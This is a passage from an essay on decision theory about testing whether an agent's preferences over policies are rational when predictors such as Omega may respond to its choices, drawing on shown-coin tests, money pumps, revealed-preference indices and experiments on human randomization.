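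This defence works if one already knows what the agent cares about. The candidate's preferences are cyclic only if he doesn't care which job he refused. An observer who sees only his choices can't tell whether he cares, but Broome's constraint lets the observer reject some descriptions without knowing this. To apply it, the observer has to judge what it is rational to want, as Gustafsson does when he says that nobody should care about sticking to a plan for its own sake.

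The constraint also distinguishes the parent from the agent who faces Omega. The parent values the fairness of the toss, so the toss belongs in the outcome. The agent uses a hidden coin only because doing so changes Omega's response. Two units of utility are worth the same to it however it gets them, so "2, after tossing a coin" and "2, without a coin" are the same outcome. The agent therefore can't restore independence over policies by adding the coin to the outcome.

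Adding Omega's reply is legitimate, since the reply changes the payoff, but it doesn't restore independence over policies either. The same is true of adding what you packed. "The beach with beach clothes" is worth 10 and "skiing with ski clothes" is worth 9, so an even mixture of the two is worth 9.5, as the axiom requires. But if you have to pack for the beach before the toss, your lottery is between "the beach with beach clothes" and "skiing with beach clothes". This isn't a mixture of the first two outcomes, so independence doesn't require its value to lie between 9 and 10.

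### Rewards for having a certain kind of mind

Anna Salamon takes up a related assumption in the discussion under her forum post *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*. A "VNM-agent" is her term for an agent that always maximizes the expected value of one fixed utility function. She compares arguments that minds will become such agents to physics problems that ignore friction. They rely on approximations, and she lists four that may not hold in the real world:

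- **No outside rewards or penalties for how a mind works.** In reality, a ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, a dieter may lose control of himself, and people may gain friends by adopting ethical principles that those friends want them to follow.
- **Independence.** A mind may consist of many smaller agents that stay together only if they treat each other fairly, and the best way to do that may violate the axiom.
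- **No preferences about the process of deciding.** The agent cares only about the external world.
- **Accurate aim.** The agent can reliably choose actions according to the external results it wants. In practice, people's picture of the world is wrong in predictable ways, and honesty and respect for others may help to compensate.

Salamon also suggests that an economy may gain power over time without satisfying independence. Someone who cares a lot about an event may spend money preparing for it, and will then have less influence if it doesn't happen. Adding a chance of that event can therefore change the economy's overall preferences about what happens if it doesn't occur. This resembles both Garrabrant's couple and the packing example. Salamon acknowledges that the couple could be said to satisfy independence and also care about a fair process, but she finds it more natural to say that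 they violate the axiom.

Another participant, habryka, replied that the axioms rely only on the second item in Salamon's list and can hold even if the others fail. In his view, people can respond to incentives about how their minds work without accepting bets that guarantee a loss, and they will then have some utility function, though perhaps a very complicated one. Salamon answered that she was describing what it takes to apply the theorem to a real mind. The axioms refer to an agent with preferences, and it is hard to say what that means unless the agent's mind persists and its choices follow from those preferences.

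Parfit's hitchhiker shows how both can be right. The stranded traveller's preferences can satisfy all four axioms, as habryka would expect. But he is rescued for being someone who will pay, before he has paid anything, and Salamon's first assumption excludes outside rewards of this kind.

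## Testing preferences over policies without knowing the game

An observer who knows nothing about the desert and sees the rescued traveller hand the driver $100 will think the traveller is wasting money. The participant who proposed Omega's game wondered whether an observer can tell that someone's preferences over policies are irrational without knowing the game or its outcomes. The answer depends on what the observer can assume about the game. Results below without a named source are derived from the definitions and are not published findings.

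### If any predictor is allowed

Suppose a function v represents the agent's ranking of policies, so that v(π) is higher for policies the agent likes more. Now imagine a predictor that reads the agent's policy π and pays it v(π) units of utility. The value of each policy in this game is

V(π) = v(π),

so an agent that maximizes expected outcome utility will rank the policies in exactly this way. An observer who can't rule out such a predictor can't call the ranking irrational, however strange it looks.

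Two prizes, $100 and nothing, are enough to explain any ranking of policies that a utility function v represents. The observer can rescale v to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking, and imagine that the predictor gives the agent $100 with probability v(π) and nothing otherwise. For example, an agent might most like playing a with a probability of exactly 0.37, like always playing b second best, and be indifferent between all other policies. This ranking violates both independence and continuity, but it is sensible if the predictor always pays $100 for the first policy, pays it with probability 1/2 for the second, and never pays for any other.

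This method can't produce a cycle, because it ranks policies by giving each one a single number. With finitely many policies, every complete and transitive ranking has a v that represents it. With infinitely many, *On The Independence Axiom* cites a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu that guarantees such a v if the ranking is also continuous. Some discontinuous rankings have no v. For example, an agent might choose one probability of playing a after a red light and another after a green light. If it always prefers a higher probability after red and uses the probability after green only to break ties, no v represents its ranking.

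Cycles can also be rational if the predictor can respond to the menu (the set of policies on offer). Suppose an agent picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. A predictor that sees which two policies are available can give a payoff of 1 for each of these picks and 0 for the alternatives. Menu-dependent payoffs can make any other pattern of choices rational in the same way. People also respond to menus, as when a host thinks less of a guest for taking the last slice of cake but not for taking one of several. Broome's constraint on redescribing outcomes doesn't help the observer here, because the agent cares only about its payoff.

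### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a similar result about inferring what a person wants from what she does. It describes her by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows her policy π and her environment perfectly and looks for a pair that satisfies p(R) = π. Every reward function is part of such a pair, because the observer can combine it with a planner that produces π for any reward function. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win but playing badly, or she may be losing on purpose.

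One might hope to exclude the silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and consider three silly explanations:

- The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
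- She gets a reward of −1 for doing what π prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is easy to write down given π, so each is about as simple as any explanation of π can be. A realistic account of her goals and biases takes longer to state. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account gives an explanation of similar length in which she wants the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that these comparisons depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

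The predictor that pays v(π) resembles the reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes. Simplicity is unlikely to exclude it either, because its payment rule restates the agent's ranking. But Armstrong and Mindermann hold the environment fixed and let the person's rationality vary, whereas in the question about policies, the agent is assumed to be rational and the environment varies. Watching a person in more environments wouldn't necessarily reveal her goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply. In the question about policies, an observer can make progress by investigating ordinary facts, namely whether a predictor exists and what it can see.

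### What different games rule out

Let p again be the probability of playing a, where a hidden coin selects the action. V is linear in p as long as the predictor's reply stays the same, so any curve or jump in V must come from changes in the reply.

If there is no predictor, V is a straight line, so an agent that prefers b to a must rank every mixture of them strictly between the two. A hostile predictor picks the lowest line at each p, which makes V concave, so its graph lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points. A mixture can then be better than both a and b, as in Omega's game, but never worse than both. If someone would pay to replace the hidden coin with a, and would also pay to replace it with b, a hostile predictor can't explain this. A helpful predictor picks the highest line at each p, so V is convex and a mixture is never better than both policies. Someone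 who pays to use a hidden coin instead of either policy therefore isn't responding correctly to a helpful predictor.

Caution about unknown odds can look just like a response to a hostile predictor. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with an example from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and another contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn than the second. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains this. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. They show that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy a list of conditions, including the weakened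 independence axiom that Hart and colleagues also use, and uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good bets to be at least as good as either.

Suppose nobody predicts the agent, but it has no idea how likely c is. It considers every probability q from 0 to 1 and values each policy at the lowest causal value the policy has for any q. This is the lower of the two lines that make up V, so the agent values every policy just as it would against Omega. An observer who sees only the agent's ranking of policies can't tell which situation the agent is in.

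Self-interested predictors can produce other shapes. The predictor's own expected payoff from each of its moves is also a straight line in p, so each move is best for it over a single range of odds. If it has two moves, V consists of at most two straight pieces, possibly with a jump between them. The value of Bob's robot had this form. As p increases, such a V can switch between rising and falling at most twice. (This assumes that the two moves are not always equally good for the predictor.)

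Finally, the predictor may learn about the policy only by running n copies of the agent, each with its own coin, and applying a fixed rule to what they do. Let A_k and B_k be the expected utilities of playing a and b when k copies have played a. Then

V(p) = Σ C(n, k)·pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ·[p·A_k + (1 − p)·B_k],

where the sum runs from k = 0 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k copies play a. This is a polynomial of degree at most n + 1, so it changes between rising and falling at most n times. With one copy it is at most quadratic, like the absent-minded driver's 4p − 3p².

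| What the observer assumes | Shape of V(p) | A ranking that would contradict this |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | Straight line | The mixture is above both a and b, or below both |
| Hostile predictor | Concave | The mixture is below both |
| Helpful predictor | Convex | The mixture is above both |
| Self-interested predictor with two moves | Two straight pieces, perhaps with a jump | More than two switches between rising and falling |
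| Predictor that runs n copies | Polynomial of degree n + 1 or less | More than n switches |
| Predictor that reads the policy | Anything | A cycle |
| Predictor that also reads the menu | Anything | None |

Allowing more simulations weakens the test. A predictor could run n copies of the player and pay v(k/n) whichever action the player then takes. For any continuous v, the value of the policy approaches v(p) as n grows, so almost any smooth ranking becomes rational again.

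The observer can test more precisely by measuring values as well as rankings. One way is to offer the agent either its policy or a ticket with a stated chance of a fixed prize, in a draw that no predictor influences, and find the chance at which it is indifferent. If a single simulation is the only source of prediction, three measurements determine the whole curve. In particular,

V(¼) = ⅜V(0) + ¾V(½) − ⅛V(1).

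For the driver, V(0), V(½) and V(1) are 0, 1.25 and 1, so the formula correctly gives 0.8125. An agent whose measured values violate the formula is not responding correctly to one simulation. This calculation assumes that the agent obeys independence when it evaluates the tickets.

### Comparing a hidden coin with a shown coin

These tests require some knowledge of the predictor's motive or methods. A shown coin allows a test that works for any motive. The observer asks the agent to rank four options:

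1. Always play a.
2. Always play b.
3. Toss a fair hidden coin between a and b.
4. Toss a fair shown coin between a and b.

For the fourth option, somebody tosses the coin before the predictor reads the agent's policy, and the agent then has the policy of always playing a or the policy of always playing b. If the predictor responds only to the policy it reads, it treats the agent just as it would have without a toss. The fourth option is therefore a lottery with policies as its prizes, and its value is

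½V(a) + ½V(b).

If the agent prefers b to a, it must rank the shown coin strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between a and b, it must be indifferent to the shown coin too. This holds even for the predictor whose payoff v(π) is arbitrary, so prediction can't explain a violation.

Consider two agents that face the hostile Omega.

| Option | Actual value | First agent's ranking | Second agent's ranking |
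|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0 | 4th | 4th |
| Always b | 1 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Hidden coin | 2 | 1st | 1st |
| Shown coin | 0.5 | 3rd | 2nd |

The first agent passes because the presence of a predictor could explain why its preference for the hidden coin violates independence over policies. The second agent fails because it ranks the shown coin above both a and b. If the observer charges it 0.1 to replace b with a shown toss, it accepts and expects 0.4 when it could have had 1. The observer can recognize the mistake without knowing these values, since the average of two numbers is never greater than the larger one.

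Once an agent has passed the test, its ranking of the hidden coin is evidence about the game. If it ranks the hidden coin above the shown coin, there must be a predictor that isn't purely helpful. If it ranks the hidden coin lower, the predictor isn't purely hostile. An agent facing the helpful Omega would pass the same test with a very different ranking, placing the hidden coin last and being indifferent between the other three options.

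The test is easy to pass by luck. There are six ways to rank a, b and the shown coin without ties, and the coin is in the middle in two of them, so someone who ranks at random passes one time in three. Running the test on four unrelated pairs of policies reduces this to one in 81.

The test also misses some violations of independence. It only requires the agent to rank the shown coin between a and b, a weaker condition called *betweenness*. An agent that weights a chance p by p² would value the shown coin against Omega at 0.25, which is too low but still between 0 and 1. A fuller test adds a third policy c. If the agent prefers a to b, it should also prefer a shown toss between a and c to a shown toss between b and c, whatever odds the two tosses share. People who make the Allais choices would fail this test if a and b led to the two options in the first choice and c led to nothing.

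### False failures

A rational agent can fail the test if it is mistaken about the coin. If it thinks the chance that Omega will see the shown coin is below 2/3, it should prefer the toss to b, as the second agent in the table does.

Economists have studied almost the same uncertainty in connection with Ellsberg's urns. Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that there is no reason to avoid the urn with unknown proportions, because you can toss a coin to choose which colour to bet on. Whichever colour comes out, you then have an even chance of winning. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, replies that Raiffa evaluates the toss separately for each colour of ball. It is equally natural to evaluate it separately for heads and for tails, and after either result you hold a bet on one colour from an urn you know nothing about. He describes people by the weight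 δ, between 0 and 1, that they give to the first way of looking at it. A person with a set of options A chooses her odds ρ to maximize

δ·u(the mixture as a whole) + (1 − δ)·(the average of the separate values of u),

where u is Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious rule. For an even mixture in Omega's game, this is 2δ + 0.5(1 − δ), so δ is the agent's probability that the coin is hidden.

Saito allows that an observer may never see people randomize, since they can do it in their heads. He infers δ from how they rank sets of options. In Omega's game, an agent that always plays b gets 1, and it would never choose a without randomizing. Yet it may want to keep a available so that it can randomize. Under Saito's formula, it should want this when δ is above ¼, and should pay up to (12δ − 3)/7 to keep a. When δ is 1, this equals the 9/7 that an agent maximizing V would pay for a hidden coin. So an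 observer can learn what an agent believes about its coin from what it pays to keep an option it seems to have no use for. However, Saito's observer knows the payoff of each option in every state, which is more than the participant's question allows.

The predictor may also move partly before the toss and partly after it. Saito (2011) argues in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* that randomizing can protect a person or fail to, depending on whether it happens before or after the unknown state is settled. In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) model a person who believes that nature has chosen a set of possible probabilities before she moves and will choose one of them afterwards, so a coin may remove only some of the uncertainty. The experimenter therefore must make clear when the predictor learns the result and when it commits.

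A predictor that reacts to the coin itself also causes false failures. Nozick's predictor leaves the blue box empty if it expects you to randomize. If it applies this rule to anyone who agrees to a toss, even if it has seen the toss, a fair toss between taking one box and taking both is worth £500. That is less than either pure policy is worth, so a sensible person ranks the toss last. The observer can reduce this problem by tossing the coin without consulting the agent, though a predictor might still penalize anyone who would have agreed to it.

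Experimenters often ask many questions and then pay for one drawn at random, which can create a hidden coin by accident. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes a subject who bets on an event of unknown probability in one question and against it in another. If a coin decides which question counts, the subject wins with probability one half whether or not the event occurs, provided she thinks of the two bets together. Similarly, an agent that answers *a* to one question and *b* to another has a hidden coin if Omega must move before the draw. Its answer of *a* is then weak evidence about whether it likes *a*. To avoid this, the experimenter can draw the question first and show it to Omega.

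People may misunderstand the instructions. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, reports experiments on choices with unknown odds. Subjects' behaviour partly reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, and clearer explanations pushed them towards the choices that theories of ambiguity aversion predict. A violation is better evidence about a person's preferences if it survives a careful explanation.

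### Paying to return to the same policy

A money pump gives another test. Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences among three policies. Like the job candidate, it pays 0.1 for each of three trades and ends up back at policy a. If its payoff depends only on its final policy, it now has V(a) − 0.3 when it could have had V(a). This is a loss whatever V is, so the observer doesn't need to know the predictor's motive.

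The observer does need to control what happens between the trades. The predictor should read the policy only after the last trade. In the attempted pump on Omega's opponent, an agent that paid to return to b could make a large profit if Omega had already replied to a different plan. No chance events should occur between the trades, because paying two fees may be the unlucky result of a good gamble. The agent should also know all the offers in advance, since anyone may pay to reverse a trade after learning something new.

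With these precautions, a round trip is evidence of a mistake unless the predictor rewards trading itself. A predictor that gives 1 unit to everyone it expects to make all three trades would leave this agent 0.7 better off. Like the shown-coin test, this test therefore requires that payoffs depend only on the final policy.

An agent that passes may still be exploitable. The sophisticated ticket holder made only one trade, but an observer using a stricter test could count it as a failure, since she paid for a lottery she could have had for free. In the version with a predictor, however, her preferences over outcomes satisfied all four axioms, so the stricter test would detect her inability to keep to a plan without giving any evidence against her preferences.

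### Consistency tests for shoppers

Economists have long tested whether people are rational without knowing what they want. If a shopper buys a basket of goods x when she could have afforded another basket y at the same prices, her choice reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. If y would have been cheaper, it reveals that she likes x more. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids cycles of such comparisons in which at least one is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when the purchases could be explained by some utility function that always assigns higher utility to having more.

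Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves $2 in the first week, and the prices swap in the second. A shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves in the first week and 4 apples and 2 loaves in the second, spending $10 each time. Each week the other basket would have cost only $8, so she has revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure how bad such a violation is by how much money a trader could make from it. He buys the second basket at the first week's prices and the first basket at the second week's prices, paying $8 for each, and sells each to the shopper for the $10 she is willing to pay. Let x and x′ be the baskets she buys at prices p and p′. The *money pump index* is his profit divided by her spending:

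[p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x)] / (p·x + p′·x′).

Here the money pump index is 4/20, or 20 percent. Afriat's earlier efficiency index measures how far the shopper's budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. In this example they must shrink to 80 percent, so the two measures agree. They can also differ greatly, because Afriat's index depends only on the cut needed to break the cycle at its weakest link, while the money pump index adds up the losses around the whole cycle. Echenique and colleagues construct three purchases for which Afriat's index shows no waste and the money pump index is as close to 100 percent as one likes.

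Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the supermarket food purchases of 494 households in a Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. Of these, 396 violated GARP at least once, but the typical index was only about 6 percent, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. The recorded shelf prices contained errors because some customers used coupons. When they tested whether such errors could explain the violations, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that the households were rational, though by design their test rejects it less often than it should.

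One household's 26 purchases can form about 4 × 10²⁵ cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases. In a comment on their paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proposed using the largest and smallest index among a household's violations, which a computer can find efficiently.

Passing the test can mean little. When Echenique and colleagues replaced the purchases with random ones at the same prices and levels of spending, only three or four of the 494 households violated GARP on average, fewer than with the real purchases. Random purchases rarely produced a contradiction at these prices. An observer testing policies should likewise calculate how often a random agent would pass, as with the one-in-three chance for the shown coin.

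These methods also assume that a shopper's plans don't affect the prices. If a shop charged her more for whatever it expected her to buy, she might have chosen the two inconsistent baskets to be unpredictable. GARP works because the observer knows the price of the basket she didn't buy. The observer usually has no such information about policies, since a predictor never reveals how it would have responded to a policy the agent didn't adopt.

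Some measures of inconsistency don't require prices. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* mentions Houtman and Maks's 1985 proposal to find the largest set of a person's choices that is consistent with maximization. The observer could do the same for rankings of policies. If the observer has to remove only one of fifty answers, the agent may have given that answer by mistake. If the observer has to remove twenty, the agent probably has inconsistent preferences or is in a game that the observer has misunderstood.

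### People who randomize when nobody is predicting them

Human subjects often want to toss a coin in experiments that involve no predictor. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students a series of choices between two lotteries and repeated some of the questions. In one part, the repetitions were far apart and unannounced. In another, the students knew that each question would appear three times in a row. The experimenters paid for one randomly selected answer from the two parts.

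When the repetitions were far apart, 90 percent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repetitions came in a row, 71 percent still did, and forgetfulness or a change of mood is a less likely explanation there. Nearly all of this variation occurred in questions where neither option was clearly better, such as a choice between a lottery with equal chances of 38, 38, 38 and 77 tokens and one with equal chances of 16, 16, 94 and 94. Most of those who switched said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, and many mentioned hedging or diversification.

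The experiment also included a version of the shown-coin test. In some questions, a student could give up one token, worth five cents, to let the computer toss a fair coin between the two lotteries. Twenty-nine percent of the students did so at least once. The lotteries did not depend on anyone's predictions, so a toss between them was worth the average of the two, less the fee. These students violated betweenness, and no predictor in the experiment could explain the violation. They were also more likely to change their answers when questions were repeated.

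It is less clear why people randomize. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review later studies in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* and suggest that people who randomize either have preferences that violate expected utility theory or can't compare the two options. In one of their own experiments, subjects chose between a fixed sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could set the odds of receiving each. On average they wanted to randomize for every fixed sum between $5.30 and $12, a range far too wide for indifference to explain. But wording matters, and in another study subjects chose a random draw less than 10 percent of the time when the experimenter labelled it "I am not sure what to choose".

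Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations for mixing. It attributes most of the mixing to random variation in people's choices, and only a small share to a taste for mixtures or an inability to compare options. If that is right, the 71 percent who varied their answers are weaker evidence of a preference for randomizing than the 29 percent who paid for a coin. Even someone who paid once could have done so by mistake, though 42 percent of those who chose the coin in the difficult questions did so in at least two of the four.

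Another experiment in Agranov and Ortoleva's review asked subjects each question 20 times, both in games against other people and in choices between lotteries. Some subjects tended to mix their answers in both settings, while others always gave the same answer. A person who tosses a hidden coin against Omega might therefore have tossed it anyway, and the observer can check by offering the same person a coin when nobody is making predictions.
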